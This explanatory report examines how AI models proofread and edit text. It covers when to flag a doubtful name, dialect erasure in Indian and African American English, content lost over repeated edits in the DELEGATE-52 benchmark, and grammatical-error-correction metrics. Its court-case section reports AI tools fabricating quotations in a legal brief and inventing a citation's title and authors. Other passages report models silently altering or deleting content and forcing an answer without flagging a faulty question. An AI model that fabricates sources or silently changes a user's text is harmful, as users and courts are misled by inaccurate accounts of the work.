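Sometimes "Jonson" appears only once in the letter, and there is no signature or earlier conversation to check it against. The model can keep or change the name, with or without a note, or ask before it edits. The best option depends on how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do.

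If the model has to act silently, it should change the name only when

odds of a mistake > (cost of a wrong change) / (cost of a missed mistake).

If the odds are 5 to 1 that "Jonson" is a typo, changing it silently makes sense when a wrong change is as bad as a missed typo. If a wrong change is ten times as bad, the model should keep "Jonson".

For a client who cares only about the finished letter, a wrong change and a missed typo may well be equally bad. Ms Johnson, whose name was left as "Jonson", would be about as annoyed as a Ms Jonson whose name was changed to "Johnson". But the caterer is less likely to look for an error that the corrector introduced than for a typo that was there all along, especially when the text comes back without marks. Saller's ranking, in which a new mistake is worse than a missed one, also reflects who is to blame.

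The table compares the options at odds of 5 to 1. The assumed penalties are 0.2 for having the user read a note and 0.5 for having them answer a question first. Nine notes in ten are assumed to lead the user to the right spelling. Penalties are in arbitrary units, and lower is better.

| Option | Both errors cost 1 | Missed mistake costs 1, wrong change 10 | Both errors cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
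| Keep silently | 0.83 | 0.83 | 83.3 |
| Change silently | **0.17** | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| Keep and flag | 0.28 | **0.28** | 8.5 |
| Change and flag | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Ask first | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

The first column might describe an internal memo, the second a letter to a client, and the third a name on an airline ticket, where either error could keep a passenger from boarding. "Recieved" is so likely to be a mistake that correcting it silently is the best option in the first two columns, and a note about it would only waste the caterer's time.

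Flags only help if someone reads them. If the user reads only half of the notes, keeping and flagging in the middle column has a loss of 0.56, and asking becomes the better choice. If a corrector flags every unusual word in a ten-page report, the user will soon start skipping the notes, so it has to flag only details that are really in doubt and where an error would matter.

Telling a mistake from a choice requires a model to estimate its own uncertainty. Tichý and colleagues had models state how confident they were in each answer. In one run, the stated confidence matched accuracy well enough to pick out the doubtful cases, but in another the model was overconfident and its ratings were no help. A developer would need to test the stated confidence for their model and task before using it to choose what to flag.

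The model also has to mention the doubt. The faulty questions in *Inverse IFEval* test this, and models generally scored low on them. Claude Opus 4 calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, but 75 wasn't among the options. It noted that there might be a problem with the question, then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value". Reasoning didn't seem to help here. In English, the reasoning version of the large Qwen3 model scored 6 percent and the non-reasoning version scored 35 percent, although the reasoning version had done better on deliberate typos. Perhaps the reasoning version tried harder to find an answer that fitted the options. An editing model that did the same would choose one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and not tell the caterer that there was another.

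In some products, the model has no way to flag a detail to the user or ask about it. OpenAI notes that when a developer builds a model into other software, the model can't know what the end user sees, and a program may need its output in an exact format. If a mail program pastes the model's reply straight into the message, a note about the spelling of "Jonson" would go to Ms Jonson. The model can then only keep or change the spelling without comment, and for a client's name the middle column supports keeping what the caterer typed.

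## What happens to dialect and regional English?

One sentence in the caterer's letter contains both "recieved" and "ain't never". "Recieved" is a spelling mistake, as a dictionary would show. "Ain't never" is a dialect marker, a word or construction characteristic of a language variety. Many people would also call it a mistake, but it isn't a typo, and other speakers of the caterer's variety would build the sentence the same way.

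### Why a dialect marker is not an error

In African American English, two or more negative words in a clause can express a single negation, which linguists call negative concord. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, give the example "can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you". A list of features in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) includes "I don't never have no problems", which uses three negative words for one denial. Standard Spanish has negative concord too. A reader who cancels the negatives in pairs can mistake a denial for an admission.

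Some of these rules mark distinctions that standard English verbs don't. "He be walking to school" means that he walks there regularly, so changing it to "He is walking to school" turns a habit into a single trip. But "He be walking to school right now" is wrong in African American English, and an editor who knew the variety could correct that sentence and leave the first one alone. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such features are as systematic as standard grammar, although people have long stigmatised them.

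Every word in "kindly revert by Friday" is in a standard dictionary, but Indian English uses some of them differently. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, explain that "kindly" in Indian English expresses respect within a hierarchy. "Please reply by Friday" makes the same request but addresses the reader a little differently.

### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

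Navneet and colleagues measured how often models remove markers of regional English. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and 539 in American English for comparison. A program searched the texts for 108 known markers and found 624 instances. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters then rewrote every text with each of three prompts, producing 22,350 outputs.

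The first prompt was to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", and the second was to improve its clarity and grammar. The third was also to improve clarity and grammar, but while preserving "cultural voice & regional expressions".

The Identity Erasure Rate (IER) is the share of markers that disappear from a text:

IER = (M_original − M_output) / M_original,

where M is the number of markers in each version. "Kindly do the needful & revert back" has three. If the output keeps only "revert back", the rate is 2/3, or 0.67.

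The table gives the results for individual markers under the first prompt, with the five models combined.

| Type of marker | Example of a change | Removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (politeness, social position) | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 708 of 990 | 71.5% |
| Syntactic (grammar) | "discuss about" → "discuss" | 467 of 830 | 56.3% |
| Lexical (vocabulary) | "do the needful" → "take necessary action" | 482 of 1,300 | 37.1% |
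| All | | 1,657 of 3,120 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted that politeness markers would be affected most, because a model can drop them and still keep the content. The result fits, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt arguably asked for some of these changes. Someone told to make an email more professional might well replace "Respected sir", and most textbooks would support changing "discuss about".

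The paper's headline figure is much lower, an average IER of 10.26 percent over all prompts. That average seems to count texts with no markers as zero, even though the rate is undefined for them. With 624 markers in 1,490 texts, more than half of the texts must have had none. The 53.1 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to a marker.

The averages for individual models have the same problem but still allow a rough comparison. Under the first prompt, Mistral-7B had the highest rate, 20.5 percent, and Qwen3-8B the lowest, 3.5 percent. The other three models had rates of 7.3, 14.5 and 15.2 percent. Navneet and colleagues attribute the spread to training data and alignment, but they did not vary either. They also tested no proprietary models, so the rates are weak evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

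The preservation instruction lowered the average from 11.56 to 8.21 percent, a reduction of 29 percent. But the second prompt, which did not mention preserving anything, lowered it to 9.34 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from no longer asking for "professional" text. If the instruction also reduced the removal of individual markers by 29 percent, the models would still have removed about 38 percent of them.

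Some of the remaining markers may have lost their original function. Navneet and colleagues call this false preservation, and its share in Mistral-7B's output rose from 8 to 23 percent with the preservation instruction. In these cases "kindly" is still there, but in their view it no longer conveys deference. Speakers of the three varieties would be the best people to make this delicate judgment, but the researchers did not run a formal study with them.

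### Does a similarity of 0.748 mean that the meaning survived?

The second metric, the Semantic Preservation Score (SPS), is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the output. Sourati and colleagues used the same kind of score. The SPS averaged 0.748, and Navneet and colleagues conclude that models keep the meaning of a text while removing the writer's identity from it.

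The number only weakly supports the first half of that claim. A cosine of 0.748 doesn't mean 75 percent of the meaning is left, and the paper gives no score for unrelated texts for comparison. The rewritten stories in van Nuenen's study averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, and most of the rewrites that Sourati and colleagues scored were above 0.95. Different embedding models and text lengths make these comparisons rough, but 0.748 is still low for an edit that was supposed to change only the wording. Replacing "kindly" with "please" should barely change an embedding, so the models must have changed other things.

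Qwen3-8B removed the fewest markers but had the lowest similarity, 0.589. This may be because it added comments or reasoning that quoted the original, which would keep the markers but still make a poor edit. Mistral-7B had the highest similarity, 0.857, and removed the most markers.

The SPS correlated well with human judgments on 500 texts (0.82), so it can probably rank edits by how much they change. But the correlation doesn't establish what score is high enough. Navneet and colleagues also found that the erasure rate explained only 6.1 percent of the variation in similarity, which they take as proof that writers needn't choose between identity and clarity. That result may equally mean that the score is barely sensitive to the markers. The gist probably survived in most texts, but carefully reading a few hundred pairs of original and edited texts would give better evidence than this average.

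### Which continuation do models prefer?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the largest study of the dialect covered here, tested which continuation of a text a model prefers, not how it edits one. The study started with 17,479 tweets in the dialect and used Gemini 3 Flash to translate each into standard American English and then back into the dialect. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the resulting triplets. In 91.3 percent of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived.

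For the main test, the researchers cut each tweet and its standard version in two. After "I was finna call you later", a model could continue with "but I hadda finish my homework first" or with "but I had to finish my homework first". Write x for the opening in dialect. The model's preference is

b = log P(dialect continuation | x) − log P(standard continuation | x),

which is positive if it favours the dialect. On average, all six open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, found the standard continuation more predictable even after a dialect opening.

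The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between continuations labelled A and B. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 chose the standard version 59.9 percent of the time, Gemma-3 chose the dialect version 63.4 percent of the time, and a DeepSeek-R1 model chose each about equally often. The results also depended on where the researchers cut the sentence. When they cut it at the midpoint, Phi-4's share of dialect choices rose from 40 to 60 percent. The researchers attribute this change to missing or repeated words at the join, and they rely mainly on the probabilities, which changed little with the cut.

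When the researchers grouped the tweets by type of marker, all six models preferred standard English most strongly when the tweets contained negative concord (clause-level constructions such as "ain't nobody"). The preference was weaker for habitual "be" and for forms like "we was". The caterer's "ain't never" is also negative concord, so it belongs to the group most exposed to this preference.

But the two continuations differ in more than dialect. A person typed one on Twitter, in one of several possible spellings, and a language model wrote the other. Models tend to assign higher probability to model-written text, so part of the gap might remain even if they had no bias against the dialect.

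More importantly, preferring a continuation is different from editing, because a model correcting the caterer's letter can copy "ain't never" from the original. The study suggests which markers a model is most likely to change when it stops copying closely, but it doesn't report how often models change them.

### Steering a model towards the dialect

The same researchers tried to shift the preference with activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs. The method has three steps:

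1. Run the model on 7,000 tweets and their standard versions. At each layer, subtract the internal state for the standard version from the state for the dialect version, average the differences, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "dialect direction" v for each layer.
2. Find the layers that matter. The researchers added noise to the dialect words, restored the clean state one layer at a time, and kept the four layers where this did most to move the model towards the dialect continuation.
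3. At every token in those four layers, replace the state h with h′ = h + β w v. Here β sets the overall strength, and w is larger for layers that had more effect in step 2.

The main alternative was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the dialect continuation after a dialect opening.

| Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Steering |
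|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering raised scores by 18 to 24 points and LoRA by 6 to 12, while steering changed choices after a standard opening by less than three points. The unchanged Gemma-3 scored 42.9 percent here and 63.4 percent in the earlier round, which is further evidence that this test is unstable.

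Steering also did better than prompting on every measure of bias, but neither prompt asked the model to keep a writer's dialect. One told it to judge by meaning and ignore dialect wording, and the other showed it four solved examples.

Three native speakers on the research team compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They found the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0 percent of comparisons and the unsteered one in 9.8 percent. They called the steered text exaggerated 5.1 percent of the time and the unsteered text exaggerated 35.2 percent of the time.

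An editing tool needs to keep the writer's dialect without adding more. A steering vector that helps a model keep "ain't never" might also make it write "ain't" where the caterer wrote "isn't". Steering also requires access to the model's internal states, which people using a chat window don't have.

### Recognising a dialect and rewarding it

A model may standardise a text even when it recognises the dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues gave small models from Google and OpenAI 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected five grammatical features with an F1 score of up to 0.91. But when it wrote the next turn of the conversation, only 5.0 percent of its turns had any of the features, compared with 14 percent of the speakers' real turns. Without reasoning, it detected the features less accurately (0.69 at best)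 but used them slightly more often, in 7.1 percent of turns. The correct answers came from one linguist who does not speak the dialect, and the 14 percent figure is based on only 100 turns.

Preference training might explain part of this gap. Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, which learns from people's choices. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after using rules to convert all the text into African American English. The reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in the converted text. All 17 also scored answers in standard English higher than answers in dialect, even when the prompt was in dialect.

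Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 dialect texts against standard versions written by people, and the results were different. Nine reward models significantly favoured the dialect, six favoured standard English, and two showed no significant difference. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, would predict a preference for standard English here too, so the reward models in the earlier test may have been reacting partly to awkward conversions. Dialect speakers had earlier rated the output of one of the two conversion tools at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The test with human-written texts also has a weakness, because the texts came without prompts and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

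### What speakers want

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Several said that software had underlined their names in red or autocorrected their slang into nonsense. One participant objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Many of these complaints are about older spelling checkers rather than language models.

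Imitation also caused problems. Each participant wrote a gossipy message to a friend, and ChatGPT continued it in the same style. One participant thought the result sounded like a 1970s film and found it almost disrespectful, while another gave it "A for effort".

Yet many participants valued help with sounding professional. One thought it could get a job applicant considered. Another gave Grammarly mixed praise, saying that it makes a person sound more intelligent and then "like an American person".

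In a larger survey, *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English AI tools should use, and found a similar split between settings. Respondents leaned towards standard English for email but were more open to a tool that adapts to the user when writing text messages. In general, they liked having an option to switch.

In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged dialect text written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. On average, they did not find it mocking or offensive, though they slightly agreed that Llama's continuations of tweets were mocking. Some participants objected strongly to particular texts. These results were more favorable than those from the interviews, possibly because Sandoval and colleagues had given the models real examples to follow.

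Other evidence suggests caution about imitating dialect. Native linguists who reviewed sample dialogues for *DialectLLM* (2026) found many of the dialect features too extreme or wrongly applied, such as "y'all" where "youse" was correct. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* found that telling a model to match a speaker's variety of English increased stereotyping.

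These objections apply to a model that writes dialect of its own, as it might in a reply or a draft, but not to one that leaves "ain't never" in place when correcting a user's text, because keeping the user's words isn't imitation.

### Requested and unrequested changes

Models have good reason to standardise a text when the writer wants it. Ms Jonson may look down on "ain't never", and the caterer could then lose business because a model refused on principle to change it. The reader in Leeds may also misunderstand "revert". However, one of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed worried that children would come to think there was only one proper way to speak. That is a reason for models not to standardise by default, but a job applicant who asks for a formal letter should still get one.

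So the user's request matters more than the dialect marker. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who claims erasure should name a better alternative and say what the output was supposed to reflect, which depends partly on the task. If the caterer asked for typos to be fixed, the better alternative is the same letter with "received" spelled correctly and "ain't never" still in it. If the caterer asked for formal business English, that version would fail the task.

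Different requests also cover different markers. A reasonable corrector might treat the letter like this:

| Request | "ain't never" | "revert" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the typos" | Keep | Keep |
| "Correct the grammar" | Unclear | Keep |
| "Make this clear to a client in Leeds" | Keep | Change |
| "Make this sound professional" | Change | Depends on the client |

The second row is unclear because the request doesn't specify whose grammar to follow. The first prompt in the World Englishes study belongs in the last row, so its rate of 53.1 percent includes both changes the prompt invited and changes it didn't. A prompt asking only for typo corrections would have measured unrequested changes much better. Unrequested changes do occur in freer rewriting, where van Nuenen found that models turned informal phrasing into standard prose even when the prompt said only "rewrite".

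When the request is unclear, asking about dialect takes less of the user's time than asking about names, because one answer usually applies to the whole text. In a letter written in dialect, for example, the model could fix "recieved", keep the rest, and add a note offering to put the letter into standard business English.

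## Do names, dates and figures survive long and repeated editing?

An accounts file or a recipe collection may go through a model many times, and each edit starts from the result of the one before. If the third edit changes an amount from 41.60 to 46.10, the fourth will probably keep the new figure, since nothing indicates that it is wrong.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up over repeated edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code. Each of the benchmark's 310 work environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need. The researchers tested 19 models from six companies.

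### Splitting a ledger and putting it back together

Scoring a long series of edits would normally require a correct answer for every step. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each task with its inverse, so a perfect editor would reproduce the original document. The method comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had already used chains of such translations to study how errors accumulate.

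One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it goes like this:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model gets those files without the original ledger and merges them into one file in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

Suppose the original has 41.60 for flour and the model writes 46.10 in step 1. In step 2 it has nothing to check the amount against, so the error ends up in the merged ledger and lowers the score. An error in step 2 would also lower the score, so the score can't show which edit caused the drop.

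Write s for the original, M for the model, and x and x′ for the instruction and its inverse. The returned document and its score are

ŝ = M(M(s, x), x′) and score = sim(s, ŝ),

where sim runs from 0 to 1. The next round trip starts from ŝ, but the program still compares the result with s. Ten round trips make 20 edits.

Each kind of document has its own scoring program, because general measures of similarity missed many of the differences that matter. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 percent of the score, the steps for 40 and the tips for 20. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. If the recipe has eight equally weighted ingredients, a wrong quantity loses all the credit for that ingredient, and there are no other errors, the score is 0.4 × 7/8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.95. A recipe with four times the right amount of butter can therefore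 score 95 percent, so a score that high doesn't mean that a document is safe to use.

### Scores after 20 edits

The table gives the average scores, in percent, for six of the models. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
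| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The three best models lost about 25 percent on average over 20 edits. Their losses slowed from about 2.5 percent per edit in the first round trip to 0.4 percent per edit in the last. A constant rate would have been 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4 percent per edit.

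Part of the slowdown probably comes from the experiment's design, because most environments have fewer than ten tasks and the later round trips repeat earlier ones. Repeating a task does much less damage than switching to new ones. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single task ten times, it kept about 87 percent of the content, compared with 67 percent when the tasks varied. Someone who asks for a different edit each time might therefore see less of a slowdown. Even with repeated tasks, GPT-5.4's score kept falling and was below 60 percent after 100 edits.

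A model that edits well at first may not still do so by the twentieth edit. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but their scores were 16 points apart by the end.

Python code survived best. By the benchmark's standard, a model is ready for a kind of document if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 edits. 17 of the 19 models met this standard for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for 11 of the 52 kinds of document, more than any other model.

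Longer documents lost more of their content. In a separate test with five list-like documents, GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of a 1,000-token document after 20 edits but only 60 percent of a 10,000-token one. The gap was only 7 points after two edits. In the main experiment, removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent.

### A few bad edits do most of the damage

Most individual documents deteriorated through large, sudden drops, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. For the three best models, drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip account for 81 to 86 percent of the losses.

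These large drops lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. Only 38.1 percent of its runs had one, so the loss in those runs averaged about 50 points. Smaller drops took off about 3 points per run. An average score of 81 therefore combines many documents that came back nearly intact with others that lost around half their score.

A change from Jonson to Johnson would hardly ever lower the score by 10 points. Drops that large suggest something like a lost section or an edit that the model failed to reverse. Small changes to single details must account for most of the remaining 3 points, though they can also occur within the large drops. A loss of 3 points over 20 edits is much less alarming than 25 percent, but in a ledger of 200 entries it could still mean several wrong names or amounts.

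### Missing entries and wrong entries

To separate deletion from alteration, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after a round trip. They did this for the 38 kinds of document where such a count makes sense:

coverage = min(elements returned / elements in the original, 1)
loss from deletion = 1 − coverage
loss from alteration = coverage − score.

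If a ledger of 100 entries has 90 entries after editing and scores 0.70, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss and alteration for the other 0.20.

Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differed less in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type. There, the share of deletions ranged from 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43 percent for GPT-4o. In both analyses, alterations made up a larger share of the stronger models' failures, but how much larger depends on the method.

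The shift makes errors harder to find. A user may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but an altered ledger can have the right length and layout. However, "alteration" is a broad category that includes duplicated entries, changed order and failures to reverse an edit, such as leaving a ledger in euros instead of converting it back. The study gives no separate rate for names, dates or amounts.

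Its analysis of document types gives a rough indication of which details are safer. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, science and engineering files scored 97.3 percent on average and everyday documents 89.9 percent. Documents with more numbers did slightly better and those closer to ordinary prose did worse, so a date in a table may be safer than a date in a letter. Repetitive documents also did better, although Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes exact copying harder. The two results may be compatible, since much of the repetition in a structured file is in labels and formatting, which are easy to predict. All these effects were small.

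### Why didn't file tools help?

In the main experiment, the models wrote out every file in full. A model with tools could in principle change one line and leave the rest alone, so Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code.

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
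| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

All four models did worse with tools, by 6 points on average. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra text the models had to process, two to five times as much as without tools, and to tasks that a short program can't complete alone. For example, a short program can sort a ledger by date, but deciding which expenses count as travel requires reading them.

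The choice of tools may also matter. The writing tool replaced the whole file, so a model could change a single passage only by writing Python code. Code made up 10 percent of GPT-4.1's editing actions and 45 percent of GPT-5.4's, so much of the time the models with tools were still regenerating whole files. The experiment is good evidence that access to files doesn't protect their contents, but weak evidence against tools that make small, targeted edits.

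### Is proofreading as risky?

Most of the tasks in DELEGATE-52 are much harder than proofreading. Splitting a ledger by category means moving every entry, while correcting a spelling mistake should leave nearly everything in place. In the benchmark, tasks that involved splitting, merging or classification scored lower, and tasks that involved changing short strings of text scored higher. But those correlations were all below 0.1, so they are only weak evidence that light edits are safer. A direct test would be to have a model proofread the same ledger 20 times, with a few new typos each time, and count the changes to everything else.

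The method also excludes requests such as "improve the style", because nobody can write an instruction that exactly reverses them. In about one step in six, the models did only part of the task. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so some of the scores may be too high.

In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers respond to discussion of their paper. They describe the benchmark as a stress test for work with little human checking between steps, not a measure of a model's overall ability. They add that their simple set of tools doesn't represent commercial systems, which can check results and use software built for a particular kind of document. That is a fair point, but the post gives no scores for such a system.

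Newer models have since replaced all three leaders. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's models may well lose much less. There seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for them.

### Numbers that sound right

Some edits change the form of a number on purpose. A style guide might require "two hundred and seventeen" instead of "217", and a program that reads text aloud has to make the same conversion. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) describe a mistake that researchers have struggled to eliminate, in which a model fluently reads out the wrong number. For example, a model might read 1,234,567 correctly up to the last two digits and then say "seventy six" instead of "sixty seven", and someone who only hears the result can't tell that it's wrong.

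Language models could already handle most English number names, so Li and Sproat invented six languages with different rules for building them. They gave two Claude models a few dozen examples from each language and asked them to convert 500 new numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did badly, and when it wrote a program to do the conversion, it got almost no number completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the six languages.

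Opus's apparent errors in the other two languages came from a bug in the answer key. In these languages, the word for "one" was supposed to come before "thousand", and all other multipliers after "thousand". But the researchers' program also put 12, 150 and 163 before "thousand" because they begin with the digit 1. Opus had inferred the more natural rule, and Li and Sproat conclude that it had practically solved the problem.

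Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so the improvement reflects the difference in size as well as eight months of progress. The test also used isolated numbers, and a model that reads 163,080 correctly may still fail to preserve it when reorganising a ledger. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a newer model makes the same errors with figures as an older one.

### Altered citations in court

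A legal citation is almost entirely names, dates and numbers, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check it. As a result, two court cases from 2025 document errors that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cited cases exist but don't contain the quoted words. For example, the brief quoted a passage on repeated motions for summary judgment from a case that never mentions summary judgment. The lawyer had written first drafts himself and then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, according to AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning*. Mixon, the managing attorney of the court that imposed the fine, adds in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer ran the brief through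 Claude, Gemini and Grok, which didn't catch the false quotations.

The case is evidence that a text can end up with false material in it after a user asks ChatGPT to improve it. It is weaker evidence that models alter quotations already in a text, because ChatGPT may equally have added new ones to drafts that had none. Only a comparison with the first drafts could show which happened.

The other case is closer to editing. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over the use of song lyrics to train Claude, and a report by Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen contained a faulty citation (Fortune, 2025). Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained the error in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. Dukanovic had given Claude a link to a journal article and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong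 title and authors.

"Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, is a real article, but the filed citation called it "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and credited it to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the citation. Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) called this a fabrication that Anthropic was trying to play down as a citation mistake. If Claude couldn't open the link, it had no title or authors to preserve and must have made them up, which is a different fault from changing a detail in the user's text.

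Two smaller errors from the same formatting process look more like overcorrection. The title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" became "Sample Size Estimation", and "Windward Environmental LLC" became "Lower Windward Environmental LLC". The new title means the same thing but is more conventional, much like the changes models make when they polish prose. The added "Lower" is harder to explain by a preference for typical text. Dukanovic doesn't reproduce the text Claude received, so the exact edits are uncertain.

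The law firm had checked the citations by hand. Its staff opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's claim, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but they didn't notice that the title and both authors' names were wrong.

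## How is overcorrection measured and reduced in grammatical error correction?

Researchers in grammatical error correction (GEC) test a system with a program that compares its corrections with corrections people made to the same sentences in advance. They have used the same few tests for years, so they can compare ways of reducing overcorrection and see how many genuine corrections each one prevents.

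### When does an edit count as right?

The standard program, ERRANT, aligns each original sentence with its corrected version and lists the edits, each with its position in the original and the words that replace what was there. It gives each edit one of 25 types, such as punctuation, spelling or verb tense. An edit counts as right only if a human corrector replaced exactly the same words with the same text.

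*The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I often look at TV", where the human correction replaces "look at" with "watch". A system that replaces "look at" with "see" gets no credit for the correction, although it found the error. A system that changes only "look" to "watch", producing "watch at TV", also gets no credit for the correction.

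Write TP for the number of edits that match a human edit, FP for the system's other edits, and FN for the human edits that the system missed. Precision P and recall R are then

P = TP / (TP + FP) and R = TP / (TP + FN).

Overcorrection lowers precision, and missed errors lower recall. The main score combines the two:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Suppose the human correction of the caterer's letter only deletes the second "the" and fixes "recieved". A cautious editor fixes "recieved" but misses the doubled "the". An eager editor fixes both but also changes "Jonson", "revert" and "ain't never".

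| Editor | Right | Unwanted | Missed | P | R | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Eager | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Researchers usually describe F0.5 as giving precision twice the weight of recall. Written in terms of the counts, it looks stricter:

F0.5 = 1.25TP / (1.25TP + FP + 0.25FN).

For the same number of right edits, one unwanted edit lowers the score as much as four missed errors.

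### Two tests made from essays

Most GEC papers report results on two tests, CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019, and multiply the scores by 100. CoNLL-2014 has 1,312 sentences from 50 essays, which 25 South-East Asian undergraduates wrote on two topics. BEA-2019 is more varied, with 4,477 sentences from 350 essays by 334 people on about 50 topics. Most of the writers were learners of English who had submitted their work to Write & Improve, a website that gives automatic feedback. British and American undergraduates wrote 50 of the essays.

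CoNLL-2014 has two sets of human corrections, called references, and BEA-2019 has five. ERRANT compares a system's output with whichever reference gives it the best score. In the 2019 competition that introduced the BEA test, the best system scored 69.47.

### What a stricter prompt gains and loses

Karpo and Chernodub tested prompts on seven models using the BEA-2019 development set, 4,384 sentences that researchers use for tuning. In the simplest prompt, they asked for a corrected version "with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed". Precision was often below 45%, meaning more than half of the edits did not match the annotator's.

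The second was the minimal-edit prompt quoted earlier. Later versions added eight corrected examples, a list of 25 permitted error types, or both. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column, calculated from P and R, gives the number of unmatched edits per 100 errors the annotator corrected.

| Prompt | P | R | F0.5 | Unmatched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 38 |
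| Minimal edits | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, list | 67.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 16 |
| Minimal edits, examples | 66.1 | 40.6 | 58.8 | 21 |
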